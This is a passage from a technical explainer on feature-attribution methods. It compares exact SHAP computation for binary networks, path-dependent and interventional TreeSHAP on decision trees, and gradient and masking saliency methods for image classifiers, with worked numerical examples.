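With only 13 features, the team could compute the network's outputs for all 8,192 possible inputs before the black-box runs. Most of the 7.7 hours must therefore have been spent averaging stored outputs.

A black-box program can do that averaging much faster by storing the 8,192 outputs in a table and processing one feature at a time. For each feature, it pairs the rows that differ only in that feature. It keeps the output in the row with the value to be explained and replaces the other output with the pair's average. After 13 passes of 4,096 averages each, the table holds the expected output for every possible group of known features. The scores then take about 53,000 subtractions. An ordinary computer can do all this in well under a second, compared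 with 2.5 seconds for the circuit. The factor of 110 therefore comes from a comparison with a slow black-box program, and a good one would probably have been faster than the circuit at this size.

Someone without access to the weights could even have built a suitable circuit. Once all the outputs are in a table, they can be represented by a diagram that tests each feature in turn and merges identical parts. For 13 yes-or-no features, this diagram needs at most 1,277 tests, whatever the function. Each test becomes one OR gate and two AND gates. Even allowing for some added conditions, the resulting circuit would probably be far smaller than the one with 18,671 nodes, and it would take less than 1.3 hours to build.

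The internals become valuable when there are too many possible inputs to query, as with 60 features, because someone with the weights can at least attempt the conversion. The experiment gives little reason to expect it to work on a similar network that large. The formula in the experiment had a tree-width of 12, the highest possible with 13 features, so it had no structure that helped the conversion, which was quick only because the network was small.

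The team also did not time an approximation such as KernelSHAP. For a larger network, the useful comparison would be between the circuit and a sampling method that runs until the order of the top features stops changing.

### Which networks allow fast scores

Later research has looked for the properties of a network that make exact scores affordable. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, use a *tensor train*, which stores a huge table of outputs as a chain of small matrices. Each value of each feature has its own matrix. To look up an output, pick the matrix for each feature's value and multiply along the chain. For the network that allows at most one 1, every feature can use the same two matrices:

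$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The chain starts with the row (1, 0) and ends by adding the two entries of the resulting row. The first entry is 1 as long as no 1 has appeared, and the second is 1 after exactly one 1 has. A second 1 turns both entries to 0. For an unknown feature, the chain uses the average of its two matrices. Using these averages for all three features gives the correct value, 1/2, and with 60 features the same calculation takes only 60 small multiplications.

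Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact SHAP scores are fast to compute for tensor trains, and that running many processors in parallel can make the calculation much faster. The result also covers several models that convert easily into tensor trains, including decision trees and linear models. For general tensor networks, where the small tables need not form a chain, the problem is #P-hard. The population can also be a tensor train, which allows some dependence between features and includes the empirical distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that SHAP is intractable under the empirical distribution, but the two results are compatible because Marzouk and colleagues use the interventional payoff instead of the conditional one.

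For binary networks, they examined three properties:

- **Depth.** Limiting the number of layers does not help. The problem is hard even with one hidden layer, because each hidden neuron can check one condition of a hard formula while the output neuron checks that they all hold.
- **Width.** With a fixed number of neurons per layer, the time grows only as a power of the network's size, though the power can rise with the width.
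- **Width and sparsity.** If the network is also sparse, the power no longer rises with the width. Sparsity here means that each neuron needs only a few matching inputs to switch on, the same count that Bertossi and León use in their first stage.

Converting the network to a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ multiplied by a power of the network's other dimensions, where *W* is the width and *R* is the number of matching inputs a neuron needs. If each of the housing network's 13 hidden neurons needs seven matching inputs, $R^W$ is about 97 billion, while a table of the network's output for every possible input has only 8,192 entries. For a network with 60 inputs and three hidden neurons that each need 30 matches, $R^W$ is 27,000, while the table would have about $10^{18}$ entries. In theory, the conversion is therefore better suited to narrow networks with many inputs, whereas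 the housing network is wide and has few inputs.

Outside binary networks, exact scores can be intractable even for a single neuron. Marzouk and colleagues note that this is true of a neuron with unrestricted weights and a sigmoid output, which has the same form as a logistic regression. On the invented credit scorecard, the SHAP scores for the total number of points needed only subtraction. Subtraction is no longer enough if the lender converts that total into a probability and wants exact scores for the probability.

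*Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) uses a different kind of sparsity to compute SHAP scores faster. Its networks have ordinary weights, hidden neurons that are either on or off, and a numerical output. With one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so each feature's SHAP score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the separate neurons. Computing time is exponential only in the number of features that a single neuron takes as input, which was at most two in the paper's experiments. On a housing dataset with eight features, a network with five hidden neurons was at least as accurate as a regression tree of depth three. This method would not work on Bertossi and León's network, because its output neuron applies a threshold to the sum.

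Leblanc and Germain's global ranking shows that a score can easily depend on the implementation. Their algorithm adds up the absolute sizes of a feature's effects on each hidden neuron. Suppose an engineer inserts two identical neurons whose output weights are 1 and −1. Their contributions to the output cancel, so the predictions and SHAP scores stay the same. But the features that feed into those neurons now rank higher, because the algorithm counts the effects on both neurons before they cancel.

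### Ranking without exact scores

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's internals without converting the network into another form. It adapts methods for proving that a network is safe for a whole range of inputs. Given a range for each input, these methods calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. Verified SHAP uses these ranges to find the lowest and highest amounts that a feature could add to any group of known features. The feature's SHAP score is an average of the amounts it adds to the different groups, so it must lie between those two limits. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the groups into those that contain a chosen feature and those that do not, and calculates a range for each part.

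The three-input network shows why this suits rankings. For the input (1, 0, 0), the first input always adds between −1/4 and 0, and each of the others adds between 1/4 and 1/2. If the calculated ranges were this tight, they would be enough to rank the first input last, without any splits or exact scores. Splitting the groups by whether they contain the second input narrows the first input's score to between −1/4 and −1/8, and one more split gives exactly −1/6. In practice, the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so more splits are needed.

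The method works on ordinary networks as well as binary ones. It finds the exact scores for a linear model immediately, and it tends to be fast where a network behaves almost linearly. Boetius and colleagues report exact scores for problems orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle, and they used them to check the accuracy of sampling methods on networks whose true scores were previously unknown. The running time can still be exponential in the number of features, as expected from the hardness results.

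## Decision trees: one function, two structures, two rankings

Converting a neural network into a circuit made its SHAP scores faster to compute without changing them. But with decision trees, the most widely used method that relies on the model's structure can change the ranking of features.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a different branch for each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Training software grows the tree from the top down, choosing at each point the test that best separates the training records by their labels (the correct outputs). Most tree models in use are ensembles. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees grown on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

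### Two trees for the same function

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its 100 training records follow the same rule:

| | *x*₂ = 1 | *x*₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 1 | 40 records | 10 records |
| *x*₁ = 0 | 10 records | 40 records |

One tree tests *x*₁ first, outputs 0 if *x*₁ is 0, and otherwise tests *x*₂. Another tree tests the features in the opposite order. The two trees give the same output for every input. Swapping the features leaves the training data unchanged, so either feature is an equally good first split, and the software might choose between them by column order in the data file.

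Five common methods give the following scores, with the score for *x*₁ first. The last three methods explain the output for the input (1, 1).

| Method | What it measures | Tree asking about *x*₁ first | Tree asking about *x*₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | How well a feature's questions sort the training records | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.32 |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost when the feature's values are shuffled | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
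| Saabas's method | Change in average output along the input's path | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Shapley values based on record counts stored in the tree | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.45 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Shapley values based on a separate set of records | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

### Importance across the whole model

Impurity importance is a global score that the software can calculate while it grows the tree. If a share *p* of a group of records has the label 1, the group's Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the labels are the same. The full set of 100 records has an impurity of 0.48. The question about *x*₁ splits it into 50 records that all have the label 0 and 50 records of which 80 per cent have the label 1. The average impurity falls to 0.16, so *x*₁ scores 0.32. The question about *x*₂ removes the remaining impurity, so *x*₂ scores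 0.16. For boosted trees, the usual equivalent is *gain*, the total reduction in training error from a feature's questions.

These scores can also be high by chance. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* trains a random forest on data about the Titanic's passengers, plus a column of random numbers. The forest classifies every training record correctly but only 81 per cent of the test records, and impurity importance ranks the random column among the top features. A column with hundreds of different values can be split at hundreds of points, and some of those splits separate the training labels by chance. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) corrects this bias by measuring the improvement on records not used to grow the tree. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher,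 2020) reports a related bias in SHAP scores computed from a tree's own training records.

Permutation importance is a black-box alternative. An analyst measures the model's accuracy on labelled data, shuffles one feature's values among the records, and measures the accuracy again. Shuffling either feature of the example makes 25 of the 100 outputs wrong on average, whichever tree produces them. The scikit-learn documentation suggests this method to mitigate the problems with impurity importance, since an analyst can apply it to test data, where a random column should have little effect on accuracy. But permutation importance needs labels and gives only a global ranking.

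### Following one path

Saabas proposed a local method, never formally published, that follows the input down the tree and records how the average output changes at each split. In the first tree, the average is 0.4 at the top, 0.8 among records where *x*₁ is 1, and 1 once *x*₂ is also 1, so the method credits *x*₁ with 0.4 and *x*₂ with 0.2. It measures contributions only in the order in which the tree tests the features, whereas a Shapley value averages them over all orders.

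*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of the trouble this causes. A model of disease risk outputs 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. A second model adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, which makes cough matter more, so its tree splits on cough first. Saabas's method now gives 40 to fever and 25 to cough, so cough's score falls even though cough matters more. Gain has the same fault in this example. The SHAP scores are sensible, with both symptoms at 30 in the first model and cough rising to 35 in the second.

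In an ensemble, the effect of the order of questions can average out. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proved that Saabas's scores converge to SHAP scores in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features. In the example, averaging the two trees' scores already gives 0.30 for each feature. Real ensembles are finite, however, and the software that builds them does not choose the questions at random.

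### TreeSHAP with the tree's own counts

Lundberg, Erion and Lee designed TreeSHAP to average over all orders. It needs an expected output for every group *S* of known features, which it gets by walking down the tree. At a question about a known feature, it follows the input's branch. At a question about an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went each way:

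$$v(S;\text{node})=\begin{cases}\text{the leaf's value} & \text{at a leaf}\\[2pt] v(S;\text{the input's branch}) & \text{if the feature is in }S\\[2pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v(S;\text{left})+\dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v(S;\text{right}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of training records that reached the node, and *n*<sub>L</sub> and *n*<sub>R</sub> are the numbers that went left and right. The tree stores these counts, although it does not need them to make predictions. This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent. For the input (1, 1), it gives these expected outputs:

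| Known features | Tree asking about *x*₁ first | Tree asking about *x*₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *x*₁ only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the first tree, *x*₁ adds 0.4 if it becomes known first and 0.5 if it becomes known second, so it scores the average, 0.45. The other feature adds 0.1 or 0.2 and scores 0.15. The second tree reverses the scores. Averaging over both orders makes the gap between the two features wider than in Saabas's scores of 0.40 and 0.20.

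The cause is the value of 0.5 that TreeSHAP assigns when only *x*₂ is known. In the training data, 80 per cent of the records with *x*₂ = 1 also have *x*₁ = 1, so the correct conditional expectation is 0.8. But the first tree splits on *x*₁ before *x*₂, and TreeSHAP weights the two branches at that split 50 to 50, as in the training data overall. It therefore accounts for the correlation when *x*₁ is known but ignores it when only *x*₂ is known. Each feature would score 0.30 if TreeSHAP used 0.8 in both cases, which gives the exact conditional scores, or 0.5 in both, which gives the interventional scores.

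This also limits the 2018 paper's consistency guarantee for TreeSHAP, under which a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. The guarantee applies to the expected outputs fed into the Shapley formula, and these can change with the order of the questions even when the function stays the same. The fever example did not show this because its two features were independent, and the order does not affect TreeSHAP when features are independent.

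### The fast calculation

Working through every group of known features separately would take time proportional to *TL*2^*M* for *T* trees with up to *L* leaves each and *M* features. TreeSHAP avoids this by treating each leaf separately and, like the circuit algorithm, combining groups of the same size. Suppose the path to a leaf with value *c* asks about *m* different features. For feature *i*, let *z*ᵢ be the share of training records that stay on the path at its question (or the product of the shares, if the path asks about it more than once). Let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the input itself stays on the path there and 0 if it leaves. The leaf then adds the following to the feature's score:

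$$c\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}\frac{s!\,(m-s-1)!}{m!}\,e_s$$

*e*ₛ is a sum over every group of *s* other features on the path, where each term multiplies *o* for the features in the group by *z* for the rest. In the first tree, only one leaf has a nonzero value. Its path has *z*₁ = 0.5 and *z*₂ = 0.8, and both values of *o* are 1. The score for *x*₁ is 0.5 × (0.8/2 + 1/2) = 0.45, and the score for *x*₂ is 0.2 × (0.5/2 + 1/2) = 0.15. In the second tree, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are swapped, so *x*₁ scores 0.15 and *x*₂ scores 0.45.

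The algorithm updates the sums as it moves down the tree. At each leaf, it removes one feature at a time to find that feature's score. On a path of depth *D*, this takes up to *D* steps for each of up to *D* features, so the total time grows as *TLD*². For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, Lundberg and colleagues could explain an output in 0.08 seconds. For a medical dataset with 333 features, the 2019 paper estimates that black-box sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably precise scores.

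Later algorithms run faster still, but some lose precision. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), one method called Linear TreeShap takes time proportional to *LD* for each tree, but its rounding errors can be up to 10^15 times larger than those of the paper's own method. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use the fact that a Shapley value is also an integral. Suppose that every other feature is known with probability *p*, work out how much the feature adds on average, and then average the result over all *p* from 0 to 1. For *x*₁ in the first tree, that is

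$$0.5\int_0^1\bigl(0.8(1-p)+p\bigr)\,dp=0.45$$

Their program evaluates the integral at eight fixed values of *p*, which gives the exact result, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 16 different features. In their tests it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. It computes the same path-dependent scores, so the ranking still depends on the order of the questions.

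### TreeSHAP with background records

The interventional version replaces the stored counts with a set of background records, usually a sample of the training data. It compares the input with one record at a time. When both would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. When they would take different branches, it follows both and notes which branch needs the input's value and which needs the record's. At each leaf, it divides the leaf's value according to how many features must take their values from the input and how many from the record.

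With all 100 training records as background, the calculation is short:

| Background record | Share of records | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 40% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the record differs from the input in one feature, that feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. If it differs in both, neither change is enough alone, so the features share the credit. Each feature's average is 0.30 for either tree. Querying the model would give the same scores, so interventional TreeSHAP uses the internals only for speed, while path-dependent TreeSHAP returns a score that depends on how the function is implemented.

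The drawback is that the running time grows with the number of background records as well as the size of the trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for explaining 8,000 outputs of a model with 20 trees, using the same 8,000 records as background. Interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds, the path-dependent version took 0.09, and the paper's own algorithm, FastPD, took 1.26. FastPD first runs the background records through the trees and stores how many would reach each leaf if the tree ignored various features, then reuses those counts for every explanation. For shallow trees, FastPD removes most of the reason to settle for path-dependent scores.

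### How different can the rankings be?

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, proved that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance. Their example has two features that range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if the second feature is negative. Otherwise, it is 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive.

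For 27 per cent of the data, the first feature is negative, the second is positive and the output is 1, well below the average of 1.74. If the tree splits on the second feature first, the scores for these cases are about −0.49 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second. If it splits on the first feature first, they are −0.29 and −0.45. The ranking reverses between the two trees, whether an analyst ranks the features by the absolute size of their scores or by their signed values. The interventional scores are −0.395 and −0.345 for both trees.

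Filom and colleagues chose the numbers to make the two trees almost equally good, anticipating the objection that training would pick the better tree, making the other irrelevant. After the first question, the remaining Gini impurity is about 0.319 in one tree and 0.317 in the other, so a slightly different sample of training data could change which tree the software grows, and therefore the main reason given to more than a quarter of people.

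Liu and colleagues found an example where a feature's score changes sign with the order of the tree's splits. Their model outputs 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 if they differ. In the population, 20 per cent of cases have two low values, 60 per cent have two high values, and each mixed combination accounts for 10 per cent, so the average output is 7. For an input with two low values, the first feature's path-dependent score is 4.25 if the tree splits on that feature first and −1.25 if it splits on the other first. The interventional score is 1.5 in both cases. The path-dependent scores would therefore show the feature raising the output in one tree and lowering it in the other. More data would not help, because the shares of cases stored in the tree converge to values that still depend on the order of the splits.

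Both examples use a single small tree, and an ensemble might average out some of the difference. The best evidence on real ensembles also comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets. They compared the average sizes of the models' main effects and interactions, which SHAP scores are built from, calculated once from the stored counts and once from background data. In 33 datasets, the two calculations differed by more than 30 per cent for at least one important effect. Using 100 background records instead of all of them caused differences that large in nine datasets. The study does not report how often the top-ranked feature changed for individual cases.

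### An artefact of growing the tree, or information about the data?

One argument for path-dependent scores is that they use the tree's counts, which contain information the model's outputs do not. The first tree records that 40 of the 50 training records with *x*₁ = 1 also have *x*₂ = 1. Queries cannot reveal this, because they show how the model responds to an input, not how common the input is. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track students' progress in tutoring software, describes the path-dependent version as roughly "true to the data" for this reason, and the interventional one as "true to the model". The counts also come from the full training set and remain available to someone who receives the model without the data.

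The data do not justify scores of 0.45 and 0.15. The two features are symmetrical in the training records, and their exact conditional scores, which fully account for the correlation, are equal. The scores of 0.45 and 0.15 differ only because the software had to split on one of the features first. When one feature predicts the label better than the other, the order of the splits gives some information about the data, but the exact conditional scores would reflect that too.

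Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the fault to an assumption that the feature in each question is independent of the known features, given the answers to earlier questions. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* calls it inaccurate to say that either version of TreeSHAP assumes independence. The example partly supports both papers. The path-dependent version does not assume full independence, since it uses the correlation when *x*₁ is known, but it ignores the correlation when the known feature comes later in the tree. Zhou and colleagues propose training small models at each question to predict the answer from the known features. In the example, such a model would learn that *x*₁ is 1 for 80 per cent of records with *x*₂ = 1, and both scores would become 0.30. Each question may need up to eight models, so the team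 applies the method to a single shallow tree trained to imitate the original model, which means the scores again explain a stand-in.

One advantage of a path-dependent score over an exact conditional score is that it is always zero for a feature that no tree splits on, such as a postcode that the model ignores. But it can be nonzero for a feature that a tree splits on, even if that feature never affects the output. Suppose a tree splits on *x*₂ first, then on *x*₁ in both branches, and outputs the value of *x*₁. With the same 100 records, the path-dependent score of *x*₂ is 0.15 for the input (1, 1), while its interventional score is zero.

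If a tree has the right shape, its stored counts can also be used to calculate scores that do not depend on the order of the questions. The first tree has no question about *x*₂ on the branch where *x*₁ is 0, so its counts do not show how common *x*₂ = 1 is overall and are not enough to calculate the interventional scores. CatBoost, another boosting program, builds symmetric trees, which use the same question at every point on a level. Filom and colleagues derived a formula that calculates interventional scores for such trees from the counts alone. After a one-off calculation for every leaf, explaining an input only requires looking up one leaf per tree. The counts in these trees therefore contain enough information, and the distortion in path-dependent scores comes from the formula.

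### What the software does by default

The widely used SHAP package defaulted to the path-dependent version in 2019, and Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that the default was interventional. According to the package's documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been "auto", which uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version if not. Two analysts can therefore get different rankings from the same model if only one of them supplies the optional background data. shapiq, a newer package, defaults to the path-dependent version.

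The explanation functions built into XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular boosting program, are path-dependent. XGBoost (2026) adopted the Quadrature-TreeSHAP algorithm in version 3.3.0, released in July, which makes computing the scores faster and more numerically stable, but the scores still depend on the tree's structure. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent scores can differ between equivalent trees, and say that the path-dependent method remains the most widely used because it is efficient.

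Filom and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who supplied the two counterexamples, both favour the interventional version. Filom and colleagues consider it better suited to explaining a specific model, and Liu and colleagues find it concerning that path-dependent scores depend on a model's internals. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 background records. Liu and colleagues would use the full dataset where possible, and otherwise advise checking that the results from 100 records closely match those from 200. The interventional version is the better choice for a lender explaining a refusal.

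It does not make the ranking stable when the lender retrains the model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) studied interventional scores for XGBoost models with correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on them to different degrees. The study attributes the instability to which of these models is chosen, not to the scoring method, and proposes averaging the scores over a varied set of models. The averaged scores show more consistently which features are useful for prediction, but a refused applicant needs the reasons of the one model that made the decision.

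## An image classifier explained by gradients and by masking

A lender can give a credit model's top few features as reasons because they have names, but an image classifier's features are pixels, which mean little individually. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. People usually view their ranking as a heatmap (also called a saliency map), in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) examines why ResNet50, a widely used classifier, finds a cow in a photograph of sheep. The heatmap for "cow" is brightest on a black sheep, perhaps because the training photographs included few black sheep.

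ResNet50 is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responds at each position. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, and the maps get smaller through the network. The network then averages each of the last maps over all its positions, combines the averages into a score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities.

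### Gradients and saturation

The gradient measures the rate at which a class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass, from the output through the layers to the image, computes the rates for all the pixels. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the pixel's value, just as one might multiply each weight in a linear model by its feature's value.

Both methods consider only tiny changes, so they miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a model with two inputs, which extends a one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues:

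$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When the inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, the sum is 2, so a small change to either one doesn't affect the output. The gradients and the gradient-times-input scores are therefore all 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if both inputs were 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoid this problem by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

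$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With the baseline (0, 0), the sum of the two inputs at point α is 2α. Both slopes are 1 in the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 in the second half. Each integral is therefore 1/2, and the scores are 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 and 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. These add up to 1, which is the total change in the output. Completeness always holds for integrated gradients, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

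Shapley values measured from the same baseline are also 0.25 and 0.75, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point along the path. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They chose the straight-line path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

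A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, every pure black pixel scores zero, so black would be a poor choice for explaining the black sheep.

A backward pass uses the weights, but all these gradient scores depend only on the function the network computes. Someone without the weights could therefore estimate the gradient by slightly changing each pixel's three colour values, one at a time, if the interface reported probabilities precisely enough. That would take 150,529 runs of the network for one image, compared with a single backward pass.

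### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM uses gradients differently. It scores the cells of an internal layer's feature maps, normally the last convolutional layer, and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

In this formula, *y* is the class's score before the conversion to a probability, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. The weight $w_k$ is the average effect of the map's cells on the class's score. The heatmap *L* is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values replaced by zero.

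Suppose a network has a single final feature map, a two-by-two grid that responds to dogs. The top-left cell is 4 and the others are 0. The network averages the four cells and multiplies the average by 3, so the score for "dog" is 3. The slope of the score with respect to each cell is 3/4, so the map's weight is also 3/4. Multiplying the map by this weight gives a heatmap with 3 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere.

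Suppose an engineer makes the network flip this map from left to right before averaging it, then applies Grad-CAM to the flipped map. The average of four numbers does not depend on their order, so the network gives the same output for every image, but the heatmap now highlights the top-right corner. Grad-CAM is therefore an implementation-dependent score. It assumes that each cell in the map corresponds to the part of the image in the same position, which the network's outputs do not guarantee.

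Everyone who uses Grad-CAM has to choose a layer. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) applied it at every depth of seven networks and found that it located objects poorly except near the last layer. The last layer's maps are also the coarsest, so Grad-CAM can locate the dog but not trace the outline of its ear.

### Hiding parts of the image

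Black-box methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, slides a blank square across the image and records how much the class's probability drops at each position. LIME first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random sets of segments and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which segments are visible. KernelSHAP follows the same procedure, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

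RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no segments. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, runs the network on each result, and averages the masks, weighted by the class's probability:

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

$M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask *i* leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it. Apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, the score is the average output when the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a seven-by-seven grid of random ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Hiding pixels individually would produce speckled images, to which networks can react erratically.

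For the saturated function above, with 0 as the hidden value, the methods give these scores:

| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four masks weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 1 |

Occlusion gives the first input a score of zero because the second alone keeps the output at 1. If both inputs were 1.5, occlusion would give both a score of zero. Saturation can therefore affect black-box methods too, as it affected the COUNTER score for the loan applicant with two bad marks.

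The RISE scores differ from LIME's but give the same order, and not by coincidence. If each region is independently visible or hidden with equal probability, a region's RISE score equals the average output plus half the average change in output when that region appears. This average change weights every combination of other visible regions equally, so RISE ranks regions by the causal effect score that Azúa and Bertossi studied in databases. A region with no effect scores the average output rather than zero.

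### What the methods cost

| Method | Work for one image |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and a backward pass to the chosen layer |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 masked images |
| LIME | 1,000 masked images |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 masked images |

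The last three rows use the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues, and the count for occlusion assumes the square stays inside a 224-pixel image. The amount of computation matters most for very large images, such as microscope slides of whole tissue samples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still describes thousands of masks as typical for RISE, and suggests coarser masks and parallel processing to make the method practical.

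### Tests with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing while having little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input, and recalculated the heatmaps at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If heatmaps explain what a network has learned, they should change substantially in both tests.

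The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method for producing sharp heatmaps, failed. It calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, the guided heatmap of a bird stayed the same until no trained weights were left. It also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model at all. Guided backpropagation is thus an extreme case of a computation that uses a model's internals but reveals little about them. It uses every weight between the output and the image, but its heatmap hardly depended on their trained values.

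The results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird's outline was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed so much that the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the slopes by each pixel's distance from the baseline, and that distance is the same for any network. An analyst who ranks pixels by absolute score could therefore get a similar ranking from a network that has learned nothing.

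Two later papers qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that every method with an unmodified backward pass responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task can confound the tests. If an image has one object on a plain background, for instance, a heatmap may have little else to highlight. The paper used images with several objects and trained networks to recognise different ones, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different heatmaps for an untrained network.

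The second paper agrees that an explanation should depend on the model, and its results do not overturn guided backpropagation's original failure. An engineer looking for a fault in the weights cannot rely on a method whose output sometimes doesn't depend on them. But passing the tests is only weak evidence of quality, because a method that used the weights to seed a random heatmap would pass easily.

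### Deleting and inserting pixels

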